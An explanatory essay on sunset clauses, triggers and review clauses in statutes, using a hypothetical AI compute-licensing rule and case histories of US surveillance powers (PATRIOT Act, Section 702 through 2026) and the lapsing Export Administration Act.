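# Sunset clauses, automatic triggers and periodic review in laws on fast-changing technology

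## Three ways to build change into a statute

Legislators put sunset clauses, triggers and review clauses into a statute because they expect to want to change it later. A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. A trigger switches a rule on or off when a stated condition is met, without a new statute. A review clause requires someone to examine the law by a stated date, but the law stays in force regardless of the findings. All three suit subjects that lawmakers know little about when they write the law but hope to understand better soon, such as new weapons, new surveillance methods, embryo research or artificial intelligence (AI).

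Temporary laws are much older than any of these technologies. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), a history and analysis of expiring statutes, goes back as far as an English act of 1571 on fraudulent property transfers, which was temporary at first. By the mid-1770s, most American colonial legislatures had standing committees to report which temporary laws needed renewal.

### One rule, three versions

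The British government's notes on the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* define a sunset provision as one that makes legislation "cease to have effect at a particular point in time", and a review provision as one that requires a person to examine, within a set period, how well the legislation works. The reviewer may also have to consider whether the law's objectives are still the right ones and whether other means would achieve them.

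An invented AI rule makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that in 2027 a legislature forbids any company to train an AI model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations unless it has a licence. (Floating-point operations, or FLOP, are the single arithmetic steps by which engineers count the computation that goes into training. A legal duty that begins at some number of them has a compute threshold.) The legislature can finish the section in any of these ways:

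| Version | Last sentence of the section | The law on 2 January 2030 if the legislature has held no further vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | "This section ceases to have effect on 1 January 2030." | Companies need no licence. |
| Trigger | "This section ceases to have effect when the minister certifies that a foreign company has trained a model above the limit." | Companies need a licence, unless the minister has certified. |
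| Review clause | "The minister shall report by 1 January 2030 on whether this section is still needed." | Companies need a licence, even if the report recommends repeal or the minister never wrote one. |

The right-hand column gives the default outcome, which is the law that will apply if the legislature does nothing. For the sunset and review versions, this is known on the day the bill passes. For the trigger version, it depends on events abroad and on an official's certification, a formal statement that the statute's condition has been met. The drafters could also reverse the trigger so that the licence duty *begins* when a foreign company crosses the limit, and then the default is no rule at all. Because the condition is an act by a foreign state or competitor, lawyers could call this a rival-conduct trigger.

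A law with a sunset clause lapses on its expiry date unless the legislature passes a reauthorization, a new statute that extends it, with or without changes. Drafters often include a savings clause, which allows existing licences and pending court cases to continue after the law lapses. Congress set the first American bankruptcy act, of 1800, to expire after a little over five years, and included a savings clause so that bankruptcy proceedings already begun could be completed.

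Some schemes apply expiry dates to many laws or programmes at once. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause in a single statute from a general sunset law, which puts agencies or programmes on a regular timetable of review and renewal. Australia does something similar for legislative instruments, the detailed rules that officials make under an act. Many of them end automatically ten years after registration, on 1 April or 1 October, according to the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025), and officials who want to avoid a gap must register a replacement before then.

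Drafters can also combine these devices. In December 1813, during its war with Britain, the U.S. Congress imposed a trade embargo that was to run until 1 January 1815. The same sentence let the President end it earlier by proclamation if the fighting stopped, or if any other event made ending it, in his opinion, "compatible with the public interest". The embargo therefore had both an expiry date and a trigger, though the trigger's second condition left the decision almost entirely to the President.

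### Why the default matters

Gersen argues that the difference between temporary and permanent laws is large because passing anything is so hard, even though the two "differ only in their respective default rules". A legislature can renew an expiring law and repeal a lasting one, so formally it seems able to reach any result from either starting point.

A US federal bill has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, and in the Senate it usually needs a supermajority. Legal scholars call these points veto gates, since a bill can die at each. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) gives further reasons why an old law can outlast its support: Congress has time for only some of the issues on which its members have changed their minds, and a small organised group with much at stake will usually outwork a large public with little. Kysar cites a 2014 estimate by the political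 scientist Sarah Binder that deadlock held up about three-quarters of the significant issues before Congress, compared with a low of 27 percent in the Great Society Congress of the 1960s. The estimate counts only issues that somebody thought significant, but few dispute that deadlock has increased.

If in 2030 one house wants to keep the licensing rule and the other wants to end it, the outcome depends on whether the rule has an expiry date. Without one, the rule stays in force because the house that opposes it cannot repeal it alone, whereas a rule with an expiry date lapses unless both houses agree to renew it. Elbridge Gerry made this point in the First Congress in 1789, during a debate on import duties, when some members argued that the act needed no expiry date because a later Congress could always repeal it. Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal,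 and Congress included an expiry date in the act.

Britain's handling of EU law after Brexit shows the effect of the default on a larger scale. Britain kept a large body of EU rules when it left the European Union, and a government bill would have automatically revoked any that remained at the end of 2023. The volume of law and the short time for review put ministers under heavy pressure. In May 2023 they proposed revoking a list of about 600 measures instead, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Controversial sunset date scrapped from Retained EU Law Bill* (2023) recounts. Under this change, a regulation that no official had reviewed would stay in force rather than lapse.

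A sunset clause makes expiry the default, but the law may still be renewed. Congress has repeatedly renewed one package of expiring tax provisions since the 1970s, and the expiry date has mostly led to more votes. Kysar objects that sunset clauses prompt Congress to act on an arbitrary date, whether or not anything relevant has changed, and that a good law can lapse by accident if the disagreements that made it hard to amend remain.

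She prefers triggers, which need no vote at the crucial moment. Under a 1981 law, for example, American income tax brackets rise automatically with inflation, without a new vote each year. But drafters must decide in advance which future facts matter and what should follow from them. This is easiest when the facts are numerical. The computation used to train a model is much easier to measure than the danger the model poses. A legislature can still override or abolish a trigger it has written. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, once adjusted doctors' fees by an automatic formula, which Congress overrode more often than not before abolishing it in 2015.

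### Revising a rule and relying on it

The case for making laws easy to revise is as old as the American constitution, which forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in the *Federalist* essays, written to win support for the constitution. As Gersen explains the argument, legislators would have to reconsider the need for an army every two years, in light of whatever had changed, and vote on it in front of their constituents. The argument is even stronger for technology. Legislators in 2027 will know less about the AI systems of 2030 than later legislators will, and a rule that suits one year's models may miss dangerous ones the next year or burden harmless ones.

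*The Federalist 62* (1788), from the same series of essays, makes the opposing case under Publius, the pen name Hamilton shared with James Madison. It warns that a government whose laws keep changing "forfeits the respect and confidence of other nations". People will not tie their fortunes to a fickle neighbour, it argues, and some will try to profit from him; nations do the same with fewer scruples. It adds that merchants will not put money into a new trade that the next law may forbid.

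Under the licensing rule, a foreign government may be considering whether to hold back its own companies in the same way. It would lose time now, and perhaps military advantage, which is worthwhile only if the other country's restraint lasts. If its own large training projects take three years to prepare and the other country's rule expires in two, it has good reason to start preparing. The review version looks better from abroad, though a new majority could repeal that too. Only the trigger version gives the foreign government some control over the outcome, because the condition for ending the rule does not arise as long as its companies stay below the limit. But the foreign government then has to rely on the honesty and information of the minister who certifies whether the condition has been met.

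So whatever helps the legislature learn tends to worry the rival. But some room for adjustment may make a law more likely to last, because a rule that has visibly stopped fitting the technology invites repeal, and the rival can see that too. The hard part is deciding how much room to allow and in what form.

### Powers and limits

An expiry date favours whoever would rather have no law, and who that is depends on whether the law grants a power or imposes a limit. A surveillance act lets an agency collect messages that it otherwise could not, so the agency loses that power if the act lapses. If a ban on testing a weapon lapses, the armed forces are free to test it, and supporters of the ban must win over everyone who can block a bill to get it back.

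Hamilton wanted a government power to lapse, with the army's money stopping after two years unless Congress voted for it. The same clause in a weapons-test ban would make a restraint lapse instead. People who admire sunset clauses as a check on government sometimes extend that admiration to regulation in general, and I think that is a mistake.

Two American laws that came up for renewal at about the same time show how expiry dates can affect powers and limits differently. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, widened the government's powers against terrorism, and Congress gave many of its provisions expiry dates in response to libertarian objections. A 1994 ban on certain assault weapons limited what people could own, and its ten-year expiry date helped win over opponents of gun control. Gersen records that Congress renewed most of the PATRIOT Act provisions in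 March 2006 after an intense debate, but let the weapons ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. Two cases prove little, but these outcomes are what one would expect if organised interests influence renewal. An agency that uses a power every day will lobby to keep it. The people a limit protects are often scattered, which makes it harder for them to organise, and the people it restricts only have to wait for it to expire.

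The distinction does not settle which side deserves sympathy. The Sedition Act of 1798 made certain criticisms of the government a crime. It expired as scheduled on 3 March 1801, which Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* points out was the last day of John Adams's presidency. Few people now regret that it lapsed. The licensing rule for AI also sets limits, and may be called a restraint law, a statute that limits what a country's own developers or agencies may do with a technology. If the rule has a sunset clause, a company that dislikes it can plan for its expiry in 2030.

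### Four questions for any such clause

Four questions help explain how such a clause works in practice: who decides that the date or condition has arrived, what the default is, what happened when it arrived, and what an outside observer could have predicted. An American trade law of 1810 is a good test case because its trigger depended on a rival's conduct and the law ended up in court.

In 1809, Congress banned imports from Britain and France, which were at war and had both issued edicts that interfered with neutral shipping. When the ban expired on 1 May 1810, Congress passed a new act that could revive it. If either country dropped its edicts before 3 March 1811 and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the country that had kept its edicts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813) sets out the sequence.

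The President decided, by proclamation, whether a country had changed its conduct. A lawyer for the owner of a seized cargo objected that this gave him the power to make law. The government's lawyer replied that Congress had only prescribed what evidence of the fact would count. The Court sided with the government and saw no reason why Congress should not revive an act conditionally. The President could still be wrong about the fact. In April 1809, under the earlier act, he had proclaimed that Britain had withdrawn its edicts, relying on an arrangement with a British envoy. The British government disowned the arrangement, and he had to revoke the proclamation.

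If neither country dropped its edicts, the ban would not return and trade would stay open. On 2 November 1810 the President proclaimed that France had dropped its edicts. Britain did not follow, and the ban revived against British goods on 2 February 1811. The brig *Aurora*, out of Liverpool, reached New Orleans that month and forfeited its cargo. Rather than rely on the trigger alone, Congress passed another act on 2 March that expressly put the ban into force against Britain and exempted American-owned goods on ships that had sailed before the revival.

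News of the proclamation reached Liverpool on 13 December, three days before the *Aurora* sailed. Anyone there who had read the act could work out the day the ban would return and what Britain would have to do to prevent it. But the ban's return depended on how the President judged France's actions, which the act did not help readers predict, and after 1809 a careful reader in London had reason to doubt that his judgement would hold.

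## Expiry dates in US surveillance law, from the PATRIOT Act to Section 702

The USA PATRIOT Act became law in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Many of its provisions amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which usually requires the government to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it conducts wiretaps or searches inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. Congress put expiry dates on some of the new powers, and later on the much larger one now called Section 702. Those dates have come up more than a dozen times. Congress usually just postponed them and occasionally changed the power as well, but four times a power lapsed, once for a single day.

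### What section 224 ended and what it saved

Section 224 of the PATRIOT Act provided that Title II, the surveillance title, would "cease to have effect on December 31, 2005", but exempted all but sixteen of its sections. *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (Doyle, 2005) describes each of the sixteen. Among other things, they let investigators wiretap in more kinds of terrorism and computer-fraud cases, share the results with intelligence agencies, and seize voicemail with a warrant. Two of them, sections 206 and 215, went on to have long histories. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a person who changes phones. Section 215 allowed the FISA court to order anyone to produce "any tangible thing" that investigators sought for a foreign intelligence or terrorism case. In 2004 Congress added the "lone wolf" provision and gave it the same expiry date. It let the government target a foreigner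 engaged in international terrorism without evidence linking him to any group or state.

Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, is more cautious than Gersen about why Congress set the expiry dates, and gives concern about civil liberties only as a possible reason. The act's sponsors gave up little by accepting the dates, because the agencies got the powers immediately and had four years to build a case for keeping them. Several contested powers had no expiry date, including section 213, which allows "sneak and peek" searches.

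Under the savings clause, the expiring powers would stay available for any foreign intelligence investigation that had begun before the end of 2005, and for any "offense or potential offense" that had begun or occurred by then. An agent who opened such an investigation on 30 December could have kept seeking roving wiretaps in it for as long as it stayed open. Doyle concludes that Congress probably added "potential offense" out of caution, to cover conduct that was recognized as criminal only later.

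He also found that the expiry date would affect provisions Congress may not have meant to end. Section 201 had added a paragraph of terrorism crimes to the list for which a court may authorise a wiretap. In 2002 Congress added two more crimes to that paragraph when it implemented a treaty on terrorist bombings. Because an amendment expires along with the section it amends, those two crimes would apparently have come off the wiretap list at the end of 2005 too. The expiry date was intended as a check on the government, but it would also have ended section 223, which provided for civil liability and discipline when officials violated privacy.

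### The renewal of 2006

The approaching expiry date prompted the government to release some evidence of how it had used the powers. Doyle reports that the Justice Department published a collection of cases in July 2004, and that an official later testified how often investigators had used particular sections. They had used section 201 four times, in two cases, one of which concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who tried to buy hand grenades to bomb abortion clinics. Doyle notes that critics might reply that explosives offences were already on the wiretap list. The figures were modest and the Department chose its own examples, but it needed votes to keep the powers and so had a strong reason to disclose something about their use.

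Congress did not pass a full renewal before the expiry date. The House approved a negotiated bill on 14 December 2005, but the Senate did not act on it, so both passed a short extension on 22 December, as Yeh and Doyle (2006) describe in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005 (H.R. 3199)*. The full renewal became law in March 2006. It came with a second statute of changes that Senator Sununu and others had pressed for, according to Edgar (2006) in *ACLU Interested Persons Memo on the Conference Report Agreement on H.R. 3199*.

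The renewal made fourteen of the sixteen sections permanent. Sections 206 and 215 and the lone wolf provision would now expire at the end of 2009. Congress also tightened sections 206 and 215. To get records under section 215, investigators now had to give the court facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant, and one of three senior FBI officials had to approve any request for library, bookshop or medical records. Recipients of an order could challenge it in court. Under section 206, agents who followed a roving target to a new phone had to tell the court within ten days.

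That was a real review, and for the fourteen permanent sections it was also the last that any expiry date would force.

### Four extensions, then a leak

The table shows what Congress did each time the three remaining powers came up, following Liu's list of the statutes.

| Expiry date | What Congress did | Change to the powers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Short extension, then renewal to 31 December 2009 | Tighter rules for sections 206 and 215 |
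| 31 December 2009 | Extension to 28 February 2010, in a defence spending act | None |
| 28 February 2010 | Extension to 28 February 2011 | None |
| 28 February 2011 | Extension to 27 May 2011 | None |
| 27 May 2011 | Extension to 1 June 2015 | None |
| 1 June 2015 | One-day lapse, then renewal to 15 December 2019 | Ban on bulk orders for phone records |
| 15 December 2019 | Extension to 15 March 2020 | None |
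| 15 March 2020 | Lapse | Return to the law of October 2001 |

The four extensions between 2009 and 2011 are hard to defend as review. In September 2009 the Justice Department told the Senate that it had not yet relied on the lone wolf provision in any investigation. Congress extended it six more times. There may be a case for keeping a power that nobody has needed, since it may matter for the next lone attacker, but a legislature using its deadlines to find out what worked would at least have addressed the five years of disuse.

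Section 215 was a more serious failure. In 2006, the year of the renewal, the government began using section 215 orders to collect domestic phone records in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Most of the public learned of this only in the summer of 2013, when newspapers published material leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The power had come up for renewal four times between those dates. Voters could hardly press their representatives about a programme they had never heard of, so the renewal votes provided little of the public accountability that Hamilton had hoped for from votes on army funding.

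After the leak, controversy delayed the next renewal of all three powers, and they lapsed on 1 June 2015. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them with new limits. Each section 215 order now had to be based on a "specific selection term" identifying a particular person, account, address or device. An order could no longer name just a phone company or a state and cover everyone there. The act allowed somewhat broader collection in international terrorism cases, where the government could get the call records of a suspect and the suspect's contacts if it showed the court a reasonable suspicion that the suspect's number was linked to a foreign power engaged in terrorism.

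### A power without a date

Comparing section 215 with national security letters helps to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the disclosure. These letters are written demands that the FBI uses to obtain certain records, such as those of phone companies and banks, without first going to a judge. The PATRIOT Act made them easier to issue and, unlike section 215, gave them no expiry date. If deadlines alone produced reform, section 215 should have changed each time it came up for renewal, and the letters should have stayed as they were.

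Congress changed the rules for national security letters in 2006, in bills it was passing because other powers were due to expire. The Congressional Research Service (2005) noted that all the competing bills of 2005 addressed complaints about the letters as well as amending section 215. The resulting law set up court review and enforcement of the letters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. Companion changes, which the Congressional Research Service (2006) described that February, dropped a requirement that recipients give the FBI the name of any lawyer they consulted. They also made clear that libraries offering internet access were generally exempt. There had been no leak on the scale of the one in 2013, but criticism of the letters was already circulating, and the deadline gave members a bill in which they could respond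 to it.

Congress left section 215 unchanged at four deadlines, when the public knew little about it, and changed it at the first deadline after the leak. The leak therefore seems to have determined what Congress reformed in 2015, and the deadline had a lot to do with when. The act passed two years after the first stories and one day after the powers expired. Without the deadline, Congress might have acted sooner under public pressure or might have dropped the matter, and we can't tell which from a single episode. But opponents of bulk collection had a strong position in June 2015 that they would have lacked against a permanent section 215, because delay worked in their favour.

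### The lapse that nobody repaired

In June 2018 the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that, under the new phone-record programme, phone companies had been sending it records it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting three years' worth of records. By March 2019 newspapers were reporting that the agency might end the programme.

In late 2019 Congress extended the three powers for three months. On 11 March 2020 the House passed a renewal that would have ended the phone-record programme and barred the use of section 215 to obtain location data. The powers expired on 15 March. The next day the Senate passed a 77-day extension, the last action in the Capitol before the pandemic dominated the schedule, according to FPRI's *The FBI’s FISA Process Is Broken* (2020). House members returned briefly to vote on an economic stimulus but left without taking up the extension, according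 to the news report *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools*. In May the Senate passed its own version of the House bill, and in June the House asked for talks to reconcile the two, but nothing followed.

The law therefore went back to its wording of 25 October 2001. The FBI could use FISA to demand business records only from transport and communications carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. It also had to give specific facts suggesting that the person the records were about was a foreign power or its agent. In April 2024 the Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the provisions as expired.

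The newsletter article *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) pointed out that officials had for years called these powers critical. The savings clause makes it harder to judge from the lapse whether they were, because it keeps the old powers available for any investigation that began before 15 March 2020. Inquiries into long-lived terrorist groups or foreign spy services can stay open for many years, so the lapse may have changed very little for a good part of the FBI's work. Outsiders cannot see how large that part is. The episode does show that powers can expire through neglect, since both houses had voted for some kind of extension but never for the same one.

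### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 also began as a temporary measure. After September 2001 the Bush administration collected international communications outside the FISA system. When this became public in 2005, the administration sought the FISA court's approval. In May 2007 the court insisted on deciding probable cause itself for each target. The administration said that individual orders took too many resources and left a gap in intelligence. Congress responded in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, which was to last 180 days (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025).

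That act expired in February 2008, and Congress did not pass its successor until July. But the act had allowed the Attorney General to authorise collection for up to a year at a time, and its savings clause kept those authorisations in force. When one communications company refused to comply with a directive issued before the expiry, the FISA court held that the directive was still in force and that the court could still compel the company to obey it. By 2008, then, there was a precedent for surveillance continuing after the law that authorised it had expired.

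The successor contained Section 702, which works on a yearly cycle. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies, write a certification with procedures for choosing targets and handling the data collected. The FISA court reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The government can then direct American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be abroad, without a separate court order for each target. It had an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the database for the American's communications without a warrant. Most of the argument over renewal has been about those searches.

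Congress has set a new expiry date each time it has renewed Section 702, and has generally changed the section at the same time, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2017 renewal act required search procedures that the court would check against the constitution. The April 2024 renewal extended the section by only two years and amended it heavily. It required yearly training for FBI staff and stricter oversight of searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups, and permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than fifty reforms in the 2024 act.

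An expiry date also makes it possible to widen a power, and the same act did so. Congress added drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may gather foreign intelligence, and extended the duty to assist to businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the extension let the government compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

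The effect of the reforms is hard to measure. FBI searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Much of the fall probably had little to do with the 2024 act, which wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI was already using. Goitein adds that the FBI has not tracked all of its searches, so the true figure may be much higher. The deadline may still have encouraged the FBI to improve its practices before it had to ask for renewal, but the numbers alone cannot confirm that.

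### The spring of 2026

The 2024 act set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump asked for an 18-month renewal without changes, although in 2024 he had written "KILL FISA" (Reason, *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'*, 2026). In the early hours of 17 April the House rejected a five-year bill with limited reforms. It then rejected the 18-month renewal, with Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement joining most Democrats against it. Shortly after 2 a.m. the House passed a ten-day extension instead. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) describes these votes.

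On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. Under the bill, FBI lawyers would have to approve searches aimed at Americans, and officials who misused the database could face up to five years in prison, but the searches would not require a warrant. To win over members of his own party, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on a central bank digital dollar. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reported that the Senate majority leader had already called the ban unacceptable. Another short extension moved the expiry date to 12 June.

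By then the dispute also involved the president's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Democrats refused to extend the power after that choice, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported on the power's last day. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill. On 11 June the House rejected a last extension, of three weeks, by 198 votes to 218. Members then left for a recess, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) noted.

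An expiry date is supposed to make legislators reconsider the expiring power. Here it also gave them leverage over a digital currency and the choice of an intelligence chief. The warrant question was argued at length, but in April the House leadership used its control of the rules to block a separate vote on it. At the start of the year, the mood of the House would have been a better guide to the coming lapse than the merits of the programme.

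### Whether the lapse matters

All of Title VII of FISA expired on 12 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Besides Section 702, Title VII contained the sections under which the FISA court approves surveillance of individual Americans abroad. Collection under Section 702 continued because the savings clause keeps any order, authorisation or directive in force until its own expiry, and the court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March. The order is still secret, but the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027.

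Senior officials had warned against a lapse, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called "devastating to our national security". The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. The more immediate worry was that companies would stop cooperating. In April, Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported that some carriers had said they might stop because they feared lawsuits. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, wanted an executive order drafted to fill the gap if necessary.

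Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), written on the eve of the lapse, dismissed the warnings as scaremongering. It argued that ordinary FISA orders remained available, so the government should be able to show a judge probable cause for any target important enough to justify such speeches. The companies' legal position was also better than the warnings suggested. The savings clause preserved their protection from liability along with their duty to assist, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it defies an order to comply.

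The best evidence so far on the lapse's effects is testimony from Jay Clayton, who had since become Director of National Intelligence. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, he said the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the number of foreign communications collected, but he still urged an early renewal in case companies began to refuse. His account of the first months is probably reliable, since a larger decline would have helped his argument.

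The government may still need the power. Once the certification runs out, it will generally need an individual order for each target. Every application must identify or describe the target and set out sworn facts showing that the target is a foreign power or its agent. As the critics say, the government could do this for a few urgent cases, but it could not do it for some 350,000 targets, many of whom might not meet the legal test. The consequences that officials wrongly predicted for June 2026 could still follow in March 2027.

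### The defence bill

The government spent the autumn trying to restore the law before that date. Locke Step reports in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that the intelligence director, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to congressional leaders in November, asking for action by 9 December. Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. More than 25 civil society groups objected in a joint letter that this would avoid a proper debate and a vote on warrants. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports the programme, thought the renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that it could pass at all.

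In the November elections, Democrats won control of the Congress that would sit from January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Himes warning that a renewal early in the new year would produce "a very different 702". Supporters of the programme therefore wanted an agreement before the new members arrived, while those who wanted a warrant rule could wait. Congress had not restored the power by early December, and it was still unclear in the last reports, from mid-November, whether the defence bill would include it.

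The government got its new certification in March 2026, about a month before the power was due to expire, and the savings clause let it keep collecting for almost a year whatever Congress did. The court order showing the later end date was classified, so a foreign intelligence service relying on the 2024 act could have expected American collection to stop on 20 April 2026, almost eleven months too early.

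## The export control law that kept expiring

Congress usually extended the government's surveillance powers before they expired, but it left the Export Administration Act of 1979 out of force for about 27 of the 35 years before the act's repeal in 2018. Exporters saw little difference, because presidents kept the act's rules in force under another law.

The act covered dual-use goods and technology, meaning civilian products with military uses, such as some computers and machine tools. Companies needed a licence from the Commerce Department to export controlled items. The constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the Congressional Research Service (2010) describes the act as delegating part of that power to the executive. *Export Controls Under IEEPA* points out that the lapses did not affect controls on weapons, which the State Department handled under a separate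 statute.

Congress had passed every version of the law since 1949 as a temporary measure. In 1977 the administration asked for a permanent one, and the House International Relations Committee refused because "such important regulatory legislation should be periodically reviewed". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the committee's report in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003). In the same passage of the report, the committee explained that if the law lapsed, the president could declare a national emergency and keep the export regulations in effect under a new emergency statute, which Congress was then about to pass.

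### Six lapses

The table's dates for the renewing laws come from the U.S. Code's *Termination date* (2014), and its dates for the emergencies come from the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

| Emergency declared | Congress restored the act | Time without the act | Emergency ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 1983 | 5 December 1983 | 7 weeks | 20 December 1983 |
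| 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | 15 months | 12 July 1985 |
| 30 September 1990 | 27 March 1993 | 2½ years | 30 September 1993 |
| 30 June 1994 | 5 July 1994 | 5 days | 19 August 1994 |
| 19 August 1994 | 13 November 2000 | 6 years | 4 April 2001 |
| 17 August 2001 | Never; repealed most of it on 13 August 2018 | 17 years | Still in force |

The gaps grew longer, and between August 1994 and August 2018 the act was in force for only nine months. Several of the emergencies also continued after their cause had ended. In 1993, for example, the president waited until six months after Congress had restored the act to end the emergency declared over its lapse.

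Congress tried to write a replacement. Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues (2003) report in *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* that the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill by 19 votes to 1 and the full Senate by 85 to 14, after a debate that ended on 6 September 2001. They also report that a House committee had already added 35 amendments to the companion bill. No replacement became law. The attacks of 11 September no doubt made the subject less of a priority. But the president had declared his emergency in August, so controls would continue whether or not the two houses agreed, and members who disliked the compromise could safely hold out for a better one.

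### How an emergency replaced a statute

The substitute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate or prohibit many international transactions after declaring a national emergency. During a lapse in 1976, the president had relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Ronald Reagan was the first to use IEEPA for this purpose, in 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2020).

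In August 2001, for example, the act was due to expire on the 20th. On 17 August President George W. Bush signed an order in which he declared a national emergency over the expiry and found the "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that IEEPA requires. The declaration gave him IEEPA's powers, including the power to prohibit the export of any property in which a foreigner has an interest. He used them to direct officials to carry out the expiring act's provisions "so as to continue in full force and effect". When the 1979 act expired, the Commerce Department lost its authority under it, but the same officials went on applying the same regulations to licence applications under the president's order.

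After that, the president had to renew the emergency every year to keep it from ending, and report on it to Congress every six months. Congress can end an emergency only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice ending one probably takes two-thirds of both houses.

Bush declared an emergency over the act's expiry, which had not yet happened and whose date Congress had set the previous November. Reagan's 1983 order was a little more careful, describing the threat as foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology in light of the act's expiry. Courts have generally accepted that Congress authorised the arrangement, and the 1977 committee report makes that hard to dispute.

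### What the substitute could not carry

The controls stayed in force during the lapses, but enforcement was weaker. Under the 1979 act, a company's criminal fine could reach $1 million or five times the value of the exports, whichever was greater. During a lapse, IEEPA's penalties applied instead. As late as 2007, its basic maximum criminal fine for a company was $50,000. Congress raised IEEPA's penalties later that year, so for most of the two longest lapses a large exporter had less to fear from prosecution than it would have under the 1979 act.

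The lapses also left the government with an ageing law. The act's national security controls were designed around a single opposing bloc and a Western coordinating group, CoCom, that disbanded in 1994. The president could keep these provisions in force by order, but only Congress could pass a new statute.

Defendants and companies challenged the arrangement in court, and the Congressional Research Service finds that the outcome usually depended on whether IEEPA itself gave the president the power in question. In *United States v. Mechanic* (1987), an appeals court upheld a conviction for attempting to violate the export regulations, although the expired act did not expressly make attempts a crime. But in *United States v. Quinn* (2005), a district court held that the regulations' conspiracy provisions had stopped applying when the act lapsed. It reasoned that neither statute had contained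 a conspiracy provision when Congress passed IEEPA, so an executive order could not bring one back.

The limits also affected where a company could appeal. In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), a company followed the regulations and appealed against a sanction directly to the D.C. Circuit. The court ruled that it could not hear the case, because only Congress can give a federal court jurisdiction and nothing in IEEPA let the president do so. The case had to start in a lower court.

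The longest argument was about secrecy. Licence applications contain commercial details, and the 1979 act required the Commerce Department to keep them confidential unless disclosure was in the national interest. In July 1999, during the fifth lapse, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, asked the department for all applications since 1995 to export dual-use goods to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The department released totals and withheld the rest. American freedom of information law allows agencies to withhold material that a statute specifically exempts, but the group pointed out that the 1979 act had expired.

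Congress restored the act in November 2000, partly to help the department with such lawsuits. It backdated the renewal to 1994, and Senator Phil Gramm said the confidentiality rule would apply as if the act had never lapsed. Representative Benjamin Gilman was less sure that the final wording achieved this. Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, then ruled for the department in a similar case, and the D.C. Circuit did the same in January 2003 by two votes to one. The majority held that Congress had protected the data through a combination of statutes. It reasoned that legislators had foreseen lapses, let the president fill them, and known that his orders had always included the confidentiality rule.

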